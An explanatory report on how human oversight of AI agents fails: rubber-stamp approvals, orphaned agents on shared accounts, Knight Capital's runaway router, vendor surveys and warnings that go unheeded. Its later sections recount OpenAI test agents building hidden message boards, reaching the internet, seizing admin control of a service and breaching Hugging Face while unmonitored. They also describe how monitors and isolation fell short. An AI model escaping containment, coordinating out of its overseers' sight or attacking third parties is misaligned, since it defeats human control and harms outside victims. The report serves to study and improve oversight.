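Volunteer and open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it.

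*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes written by a person and an AI tool together were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from people who did not own any of the code they were changing. These contributors were the least likely to know the code, yet they got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the projects' core members. However, some of their changes may have been trivial.

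### How users approve an agent's actions

Software developers often review a coding agent's actions as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how they do this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

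Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be overseeing it more effectively with far fewer approvals. At the time, Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a setting they never liked.

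The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, that users are paying less attention. Someone who no longer approves individual steps can intervene only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even as attention falls. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user noticed an error. In Anthropic's classification, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. To distinguish between the two explanations, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful or mistaken actions occurred in each group's sessions and what share users stopped in time.

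People were also less often involved in harder tasks. In data from other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is another form of the 42-second problem.

By August 2026 Anthropic was arguing that individual approvals did little good. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, software, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would also approve,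 so the figure alone does not prove inattention.

A test with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Simon Willison, an independent software commentator, writes that partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts, and the testing firm recorded whether the tester approved it. According to the software vendor Hyrax, 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The screening software blocked 89% of the same commands.

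Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Paid testers may also have had less to lose than someone working on their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. Even so, five out of six people missed the command near the start of a session, before they could have become very tired, so many were probably never reading the prompts closely.

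### When a signature replaces a review

The person who signs off on a decision may not be the one who suffers from a poor review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. A computer system checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the test or procedure was not on the list, the system passed the claim to a doctor to sign the denial. Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the signature made it appear that one had.

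Cigna disputed the account. It said the system was simple sorting software rather than AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Patients could still receive a bill. Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

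The dispute shows why it matters who designs the review. If ProPublica's account is right, the company built a process that gave the doctors no chance to read carefully, whereas the wholesaler's supervisor gradually stopped doing so. In that case, training the doctors to resist automation bias would have achieved nothing, because they never saw the files.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, has argued that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to do what they ask, partly because of automation bias. The requirement nevertheless makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system causes harm, the agency that bought it and the company that built it can blame the person who was supposed to catch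 the error. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could examine that case before the agency went ahead.

Green wrote about governments, but a firm can use a reviewer in the same way. The wholesaler's board might have refused to let an agent pay invoices unsupervised, but readily agreed once it heard that a supervisor would sign off every payment. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a similar point about organisations that nominally keep a human reviewer who no longer has the time, evidence or authority to review properly. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not establish how common this is.

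Weak review may still be better than none, which is the difficulty with Green's proposal. The testers who refused the dangerous command prevented about one in seven of the harmful actions. That is a gain if the alternative is an agent with no checks. But if a firm would otherwise have kept the agent away from the payment system, or bought screening software, the reviewer has made the firm less safe.

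### Giving reviewers less to review

One reply to Green is that reviewers do badly because firms ask them to review too much, too often and at the wrong moments. Suppose the reviewer with 600 actions a day gets six faulty ones, and that a two-minute review catches 90% of faults while a 42-second review catches 30%. If she spends 42 seconds on every action, she catches 1.8 faults a day on average. If she spends two minutes on each of 210 actions chosen at random and ignores the rest, she catches 1.9, which is hardly different.

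Choosing by risk helps much more. Suppose she can pick out the 180 riskiest actions, such as payments to new suppliers or changes to bank details, and four of the six faults are among them. By reviewing those properly, she catches 3.6 faults a day, twice as many as by skimming. She has an hour left, enough to review 30 actions chosen at random from the other 420. She would find a fault among these only about once every eight days, but the firm could notice if the supposedly safe actions became less safe. Without this sample, the firm could be wrong indefinitely about which actions are risky.

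Those catch rates are invented, and the advantage disappears if the firm cannot tell which actions are risky. The fuel surcharges at the wholesaler were small, regular payments to a familiar haulier, so almost any ranking by risk would have put them near the bottom. With 40 surcharges a week among a few thousand payments, a random sample would probably have included one within weeks, but the reviewer would have needed to know about the new contract to spot the problem.

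Firms can also ask reviewers for fewer, better-timed decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed and 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes all the work before it starts, so the user can judge whether the agent has understood the task, which a request to run a single command rarely shows. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people may reject a plan over taste, but they suggest that the same users who click through prompts will read something when their answer could change the result. Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. They also propose that reviewers of important decisions write their reasons in their own words, which is harder to do without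 reading than clicking "approve".

None of this works unless the reviewer has time reserved for reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official target was based on merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent an afternoon reading a colleague's code carefully had less to show for it than one who spent it producing more code. They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of which code people no longer review. For the agent with 600 actions a day, that would mean reserving the reviewer's seven hours in the staffing plan and naming a substitute for when she is away.

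## How systems lose their owners and drop out of the records

When a reviewer signs without reading, the firm at least knows that the system exists and has made somebody responsible for it, but other systems end up with no owner and no record that they are running. This seldom happens because of one bad decision. As a system moves from trial to daily use to obsolescence, somebody should update its record at each change but has no pressing reason to.

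### From trial to orphan

Suppose that in April a buyer at a wholesaler switches on an AI agent that came with an update to the company's email software. The agent reads suppliers' messages and keeps a shared spreadsheet of expected delivery dates for 2,000 products. She plans to try it for four weeks.

Nobody adds the agent to the inventory, though it should now have an entry with her name, its purpose and the date the trial ends. This is because the company has already paid for the software, so IT and finance receive no purchase request, and a four-week trial does not feel like a deployment. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists several ways agents bypass formal purchasing, including plugins, short internal scripts and features that somebody switches on in existing software.

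Employees who use unapproved AI tools often know that they need approval. According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), only 6% of workers who used such tools said they had not known this. 78% said their team already used the tools and considered it normal, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult.

The buyer's agent next needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let software into other systems. It should get its own account, and the IT department's access records should name the buyer as its owner. But a new account would take a week, so she connects the agent through the purchasing department's shared account, which can read the suppliers' mailbox and write to the shared drive. That account can also place orders, so the agent can now place them too, though it doesn't need to.

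Such borrowing is common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes computer security. In the survey, 43% of respondents said their agents used a shared or generic account to identify themselves to other systems, 31% said agents used a person's account, and only 36% said agents had dedicated identities. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Setting up an agent's login properly took one to three days at 23% of organisations and four to ten days at another 20%. Baron suggests that this effort makes shared accounts a tempting shortcut.

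By June, the wholesaler's salespeople are copying dates from the spreadsheet into quotes, and a web developer has linked the company's product pages to it. A record of who uses the agent's output should list both, but nobody keeps one, because anyone with access to the shared drive can read the spreadsheet without asking.

In October the buyer leaves for another company. The personnel department records her departure and IT closes her account, but neither has a record linking her to the agent. The inventory should now show a new owner, but it still has no entry for the agent. The agent keeps running because it uses the shared account. If it had used her own account, it would have stopped that day, and complaints from sales would have forced somebody to find out what it was.

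In January, the wholesaler buys an ordering system in which suppliers confirm delivery dates directly, so it no longer needs the agent. The firm should now cancel the agent's access, switch it off and record it as retired. The team installing the new system retires the old software listed in the inventory, but the agent was never listed, so the team misses it. Suppliers gradually stop emailing delivery dates, the spreadsheet becomes outdated, and the website keeps displaying the spreadsheet's contents.

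Firms seem to take more care setting up agents than retiring them. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents said their organisation clearly documented what its agents were for, but only 21% said it had a formal process for retiring them, and 19% were highly confident that retired agents were completely gone. Someone has to get a new agent a working login before it can do anything, either through the IT department or by finding a way round it, but an obsolete agent can stay in place without anyone doing anything.

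### Why turning a system off feels risky

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes how software accumulates users that its builders do not know about. A team stores its machine-learning model's predictions where other teams can access them, and engineers on those teams start feeding them into their own systems, which the paper calls "undeclared consumers". The model's team can then no longer change the model safely, even to improve it, because it cannot tell what else the change will affect. The paper notes that engineers with a deadline will naturally use the most convenient data unless access restrictions stop them. It draws on the researchers' experience and does not measure how often this happens.

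Hidden users can also create feedback loops. Suppose the wholesaler's website shows the agent's long delivery estimate for a pump, and customers stop ordering it. The wholesaler then buys fewer pumps, so the manufacturer gives its orders lower priority and delivers them later. The agent's estimate now looks accurate, but only because publishing it led to the delay.

Agents depend on other systems in much the same way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and found that some had built their instructions and tests around the behaviour of one AI model. Moving to a newer model could break the agent, so these teams kept the old model running as well. They knew what depended on the old model, but when nobody knows what depends on a system, the safest choice for any one employee is usually to leave it running.

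Suppose a technician at the wholesaler finds the delivery-date agent in June. It costs €30 a month to run. He thinks there is a 10% chance that turning it off would break something and cost the company €15,000, an expected loss of €1,500. He also thinks that leaving it on carries a 4% chance each year of a €100,000 loss, perhaps because it misreads a message and places a large order. The expected loss from leaving it on is €4,000 a year, plus €360 in running costs. On these figures, the company should turn it off.

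The technician has good reason not to turn the system off. If the product pages fail when he does, everyone will know within the hour who did it. Nobody will trace the loss to him if he leaves it on and it places a bad order two years later. The system also has no owner he could ask what would break.

He could turn the agent off for an hour on a quiet morning and see who complains. This would limit the damage and would probably reveal the link to the website, but not a report that somebody runs from the spreadsheet at the end of each quarter, so he would need to keep a way to restart the agent for at least three months. He would also need permission to cause a small disruption, which a firm can give in advance by making such tests a normal part of retiring a system.

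### Knight Capital

Sculley and colleagues cited Knight Capital's 2012 loss as a warning about obsolete code. The trading firm's order router was conventional software rather than an AI agent, but the accident involved a forgotten function, missing records and staff who had no agreed way to stop the system. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

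Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different place in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg could no longer stop sending orders, but nobody was using it, so nothing went wrong for seven years.

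In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code.

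The exchange's programme began on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders to fill customers' orders that it had already filled. Senior staff could see a large position building in one of Knight's internal accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the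 growing position was coming from.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technology staff tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, on which it lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved market prices, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

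That rule also required Knight to keep a written description of its controls. The compliance department's first list of systems and controls was incomplete, and a later version omitted a major trading group. Another trading desk did not appear in the document until July 2012, nearly a year after the rule took effect, although it had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Staff spent considerable time correcting the document before they could evaluate any controls, and their reviews never considered unused code on the servers.

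An owner for Power Peg could have made the most difference in 2005, because whoever moved the counter would have had someone to consult. The SEC concluded that a retest at that point could have revealed the fault. By 2012, Power Peg had been unused for nine years, and an owner might easily have forgotten about it. The emails also needed an owner, and the SEC found that including them in Knight's routine monitoring could have prevented the accident.

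If Knight had removed Power Peg in 2003, the reused setting would have had no old function to activate. Knight planned to delete it in 2012, but only as part of installing the replacement, so the one server it missed kept the old code and did not get the new code. Removing the old code in a separate step, and confirming that it was gone from all eight servers, would probably have exposed the mistake before trading began.

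A stop procedure would not have fixed the fault, but it would have greatly reduced the loss. If the loss built up evenly over the 45 minutes, it grew by about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so trading could have ended almost at once if Knight had made the account's $2 million limit stop the router automatically. Even an instruction to disconnect first and diagnose later would have kept staff from removing the new code from the working servers.

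### Surveys of unknown and unowned agents

The public knows about Knight's incomplete records because a regulator investigated a very large loss. For ordinary firms, most of the evidence on forgotten agents comes from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance conducted two in January 2026, the one Baron describes and the one behind *Autonomous but Not Controlled*. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, commissioned another in March. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey by Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security. IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) draws on a survey of senior executives in 23 industries.

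| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Question, in paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit (access management for agents) | Which team is mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can access? | 9% said there was no clear owner |
| | | | Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended? | 15% unsure |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security (agent discovery and access control) | In the past year, have you discovered an agent or workflow that security or IT did not know about? | 82% yes |
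| Okta | 292 executives | Okta (access management) | How confident are you that your organisation can see which AI tools are in use? | 90% confident |
| | 492 knowledge workers | | Have you ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security? | 52% yes |
| Salt Labs, in ITPro | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Salt Security (security for agents and software connections) | In the past year, has an agent done something unintended, unexpected or unauthorised? | 49.8% confirmed or suspected it |
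| | | | Can you trace everything an agent did, from instruction to outcome? | 12.5% consistently, for all agents |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 1,006 senior executives | IBM (AI software and consulting) | Does your organisation keep a complete AI inventory? | 18% yes |
| | | | Does your organisation know where its AI is in use? | 27% yes |

Every sponsor sells something marketed as reducing the problem its survey describes. Aembit and Token Security also helped write the questionnaires for the surveys they paid for, although the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Other companies use the figures in their marketing. When the software company Dataiku launched a product for finding agents, Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* cited IBM's inventory figure to explain why firms needed it.

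A sponsor's commercial interest can affect which questions a survey includes and how the results are reported, though it does not make the answers false. In Baron's survey, 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The other 68% presumably included people who could do so fairly well. The report's summary makes the stronger claim that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" the two, and ITPro's article goes further, saying that 68% can't accurately identify agents' activity.

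IBM's inventory figure has a similar problem. *AI in motion* says in one place that 18% of organisations maintain a "complete" inventory and in another that 18% maintain a "current" one. A list can be complete when compiled and then go out of date, or it can have up-to-date entries but omit half the systems. Neither figure shows how much is missing, so a firm that has overlooked one trivial tool may count the same as a firm with no list at all.

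The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release states that 82% of organisations "have" unknown agents, but the figure is the share that found one during the year. An agent is no longer unknown once the firm has discovered it, and firms that search carefully will find more than firms that never look, so some of the 82% may reflect good practice. The Alliance also says that this figure contradicts the belief of 68% of respondents that they had strong visibility. At least 50% of all respondents must be in both groups, but somebody whose team finds and registers an unknown agent could reasonably feel confident as a result. That explanation is weaker for the 41% who made such discoveries more than once.

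The surveys also count different things. Okta's question about autonomous agents gives as examples Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use as assistants. Its question about unapproved use covers any AI tool, so an employee who once pasted an email into a chatbot at home would answer yes, although that leaves nothing running at the company. The Cloud Security Alliance's question includes "workflows" as well as agents. People within one organisation may also disagree about what to count, as 63% of Baron's respondents said that different teams described AI agents inconsistently.

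Differences in wording and sampling may explain why the results of similar surveys differ so widely. In Baron's survey, 9% reported no clear owner for agents' identity and access. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the vendor Oasis Security, 51% reported no clear ownership or accountability. Chance cannot account for this gap, because with a random sample of 228 people it would typically move a result near 9% by no more than four percentage points. The share of organisations with an agent-related incident in the past year was 65% in the survey for Token Security and 47% in the Alliance's survey for Zenity, another security vendor.

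Okta contrasts the confidence of the executives it surveyed with the behaviour of the workers, but the two groups may not have come from the same companies, so an executive in France could be right to feel confident even if many American workers use unapproved tools. All of the workers had used AI for work in the previous three months, so the 52% does not apply to employees in general. The rate also ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States.

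Surveys miss systems that respondents do not know about. A security manager can report an agent that her team found last month, but not the ones it missed. In Baron's survey, a third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. Some may work at firms where nobody keeps track, and others may have colleagues who handle it, but both groups would answer "unsure".

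Looking directly at companies' systems avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on anyone's memory. Salt Labs examined data from its customers and found that the share of customers with infrastructure for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, rose from 16.7% to 22% between January and August 2026. But the data cover only Salt's customers, and finding a connection point does not show whether the agent using it has an owner.

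### Agents that people supervise closely

Pan and colleagues describe a much more orderly use of agents. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed people who build agents and selected 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot phase. Among systems whose builders answered the question, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% fewer than five. About 93% served people rather than other software. In 16 of the 20 cases they studied through interviews, the team had laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams let the agent read data but not change it, or had an engineer carry out its recommendations.

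Another finding, that 74% relied on people to check the agents' output, is based on only 31 answers. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and companies chose whether to take part. Pan and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Many firms have also expanded their use of agents since the study ended.

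These results can be accurate even if many firms have lost track of agents. Pan and colleagues spoke to people who were building or running an agent, so most of the agents in their study had somebody who could answer questions about them. The security professionals in the other surveys were more likely to encounter agents that nobody had told them about. Neither method covers orphaned agents that nobody has discovered.

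Close supervision also makes some agents harder to lose track of. An agent that needs a person's approval every few steps will stop soon after its owner leaves, and the people who depend on it will ask why. This protection disappears if its requests go to a shared queue where somebody approves them without reading them. The wholesaler's delivery-date agent never requested approval, so it kept running as before when the buyer left.

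## Why internal warnings do not lead to action

An orphaned system has nobody to receive warnings about it. But warnings also fail at firms that know a system exists and keep staff on call for it, because several steps have to succeed before a warning leads to action. Something has to record the problem, and a person or program has to notice the record. Somebody then has to understand what it means and tell someone with the authority to change or stop the system, who has to act on it.

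The wholesaler's bookkeeper noticed the haulier's surcharges and understood they were wrong, but her message went to a mailbox that nobody read. Knight Capital's 97 emails failed at an earlier stage, because staff never noticed them.

If each of the five stages independently works 90% of the time, a warning leads to action 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfecting one stage, such as monitoring, raises this only to 66%. Adding a second warning by a separate route helps more, because at least one of the two then leads to action 83% of the time. In many firms, though, separate warnings reach the same few people, working to the same deadlines, so the warnings tend to fail together.

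### OpenAI's missing audit logs

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost part of its records for about three months without noticing. Other firms build products on its models through its API Platform. The platform's audit logs let these customers see who created an access key, added a user or deleted a project.

In November 2025, engineers at OpenAI split a large program into smaller ones and failed to set up one of them correctly for publishing these logs. OpenAI later explained that the entries from that program then disappeared. A second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It found out on 19 February 2026, when customers complained. Engineers opened an incident at 16:47 and released a fix at 19:04, about three months after the problem began.

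OpenAI could reconstruct many of the entries from other data, but the record of who made each change is permanently lost. A customer trying to trace an orphaned agent from that period might learn when someone created its access key but not whom to ask about it.

OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of entry. These work well for busy logs, since a log that usually gets 1,000 entries a day and then gets none has obviously failed. But a log that averages one entry a month would be empty in about 37% of months by chance, so its owner would need to wait three months before the lack of entries became suspicious. A firm can avoid the wait by writing a harmless test entry every day and checking that it arrives.

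### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report the company released with it on 26 August.

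Agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. The first warning came around that time, when a team at OpenAI saw both an agent using this improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team it was or whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to one of the security evaluations and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

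The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, staff opened a security incident and discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for this response.

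Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and built a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) in TIME. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

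The alert that led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he had learned how serious the episode was from a member of the security team, who wrote that he had never seen anything like it.

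### What the July responders were missing

The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first successful internet access on 26 May. Only part of that time was detection lag. If the on-call staff had the authority to stop the evaluation on 27 June, the lag ended after 32 days, and for the remaining 22 the company had the warning but did not fully act on it. Faster detection would not have shortened those 22 days.

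On 5 July, the responders understood that something had compromised a server, and they acted quickly. Closing the known weaknesses and rebuilding the server was a reasonable response, but it did little about the agents' reasons for looking for a way out. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Agents that could not solve a task by the intended means kept searching for other ways, so closing one route mostly led them to find another.

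Someone who knew what the May team had seen would have had reason to suspect this, because the agents had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet for weeks. The missed warning may also have affected the agents. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack while the board and the internet access were available. It later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on.

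Metz and Stone reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. OpenAI says that a team knew but the leaders of the July response did not. Both accounts can be true, but who knew about the problem affects what needs repair. Better channels for raising warnings would help a firm whose staff keep them to themselves, but if leaders hear a warning and carry on, the firm needs a different fix.

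The responders on 27 June connected the message board to an evaluation, eight days before the July incident began. Since some of the people who handle incidents already had this information, the failure is harder to explain as a lack of communication between a research team and the security staff. OpenAI has not said why the information did not reach the responders' leaders, or whether anyone consulted the June findings on 5 July.

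In a harsher account, a letter to Altman on 2 September, United States Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company allowed evaluations to continue each time. This is accurate for June. In July, OpenAI interrupted the evaluations to make repairs and restarted them two days later, before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

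Casar also objected that OpenAI had not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or responded to reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. He criticised the limits on the outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which did not cover the events of May. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether there were warnings before the May sighting, the first that OpenAI has described.

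OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have".

### The evaluations that the monitors did not cover

The tool that raised the June alert could show that something was probing the network, but not why. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors could have helped explain it. They read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and flag signs that the model is cheating or trying to get around restrictions. Before the incident, these monitors ran on many training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach.

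The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which summarises reporting by Reuters and others, gives two likely reasons. Models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, and the company ran so many evaluations at once that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI also assumed that the agents would stay inside the isolated environment, so it had fewer checks to detect an escape.

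Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

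If the newspaper's account is right, this warning got through the first four stages and failed at the last. The executives had the authority to slow the tests but decided that the schedule mattered more. Even if they had acted on the warning, the breach might still have happened, because the agents might have got past whatever measure they chose.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI used its investigation of the incident to improve them and then judged them on the same incident. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had used to improve the monitors. It would also count false alarms, because staff soon learn to ignore a monitor that pages them too often.

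Even if the estimate is correct, the extra alert would have followed earlier ones that had not persuaded staff to act, including one 14 days before the first breach of Hugging Face and another six days before it. The new alert might well have persuaded them, because some agents had written in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. That is much harder to mistake for a routine technical fault than odd network traffic is. The monitors might have been most useful for helping staff understand the warnings they already had.

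### When harmless anomalies become normal

The decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June resembles a pattern the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal after a flight in 1981. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle had returned safely and their analysis suggested that the seals had enough safety margin to tolerate it. When damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm the earlier judgment, and the engineers came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them.

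Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules and made decisions that looked sensible at the time. The problem built up over many of these decisions, and nobody decided in one step to fly with badly damaged seals.

Most people treat a run of harmless outcomes as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose engineers find an anomaly and think it equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% risk of disaster each time it occurs. If it is dangerous, the chance of it occurring ten times without a disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten safe occurrences therefore lower the probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to 0.6/1.6, or about 37%. Past outcomes are an even poorer guide with AI agents, because a newer model may be able to exploit an opening that an older one could not.

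Parts of the OpenAI case fit Vaughan's account well. An unnamed employee told TIME that models had escaped from isolated environments before and that the company always tried to fix the openings they had used. A team that has handled several escapes without serious harm could easily see the next one as another repair job. The July response went much like that, with a restart two days after the incident began.

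A lawsuit may reveal how often such escapes happened. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and argued that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint also claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these cases public. Altman has rejected the state's account. Even if the number is right, it may include trivial cases and some from after July, so it cannot yet show what staff had grown used to by 27 June.

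The account fits the leaders of the July response less well. People can grow used to an anomaly only if they have seen it before, and these leaders reportedly did not know about the message board. Vaughan explained that kind of failure separately, as structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything. As an organisation divides work among specialists, each group sees part of a problem, and the reports they pass to each other leave out the details that would show how serious it is.

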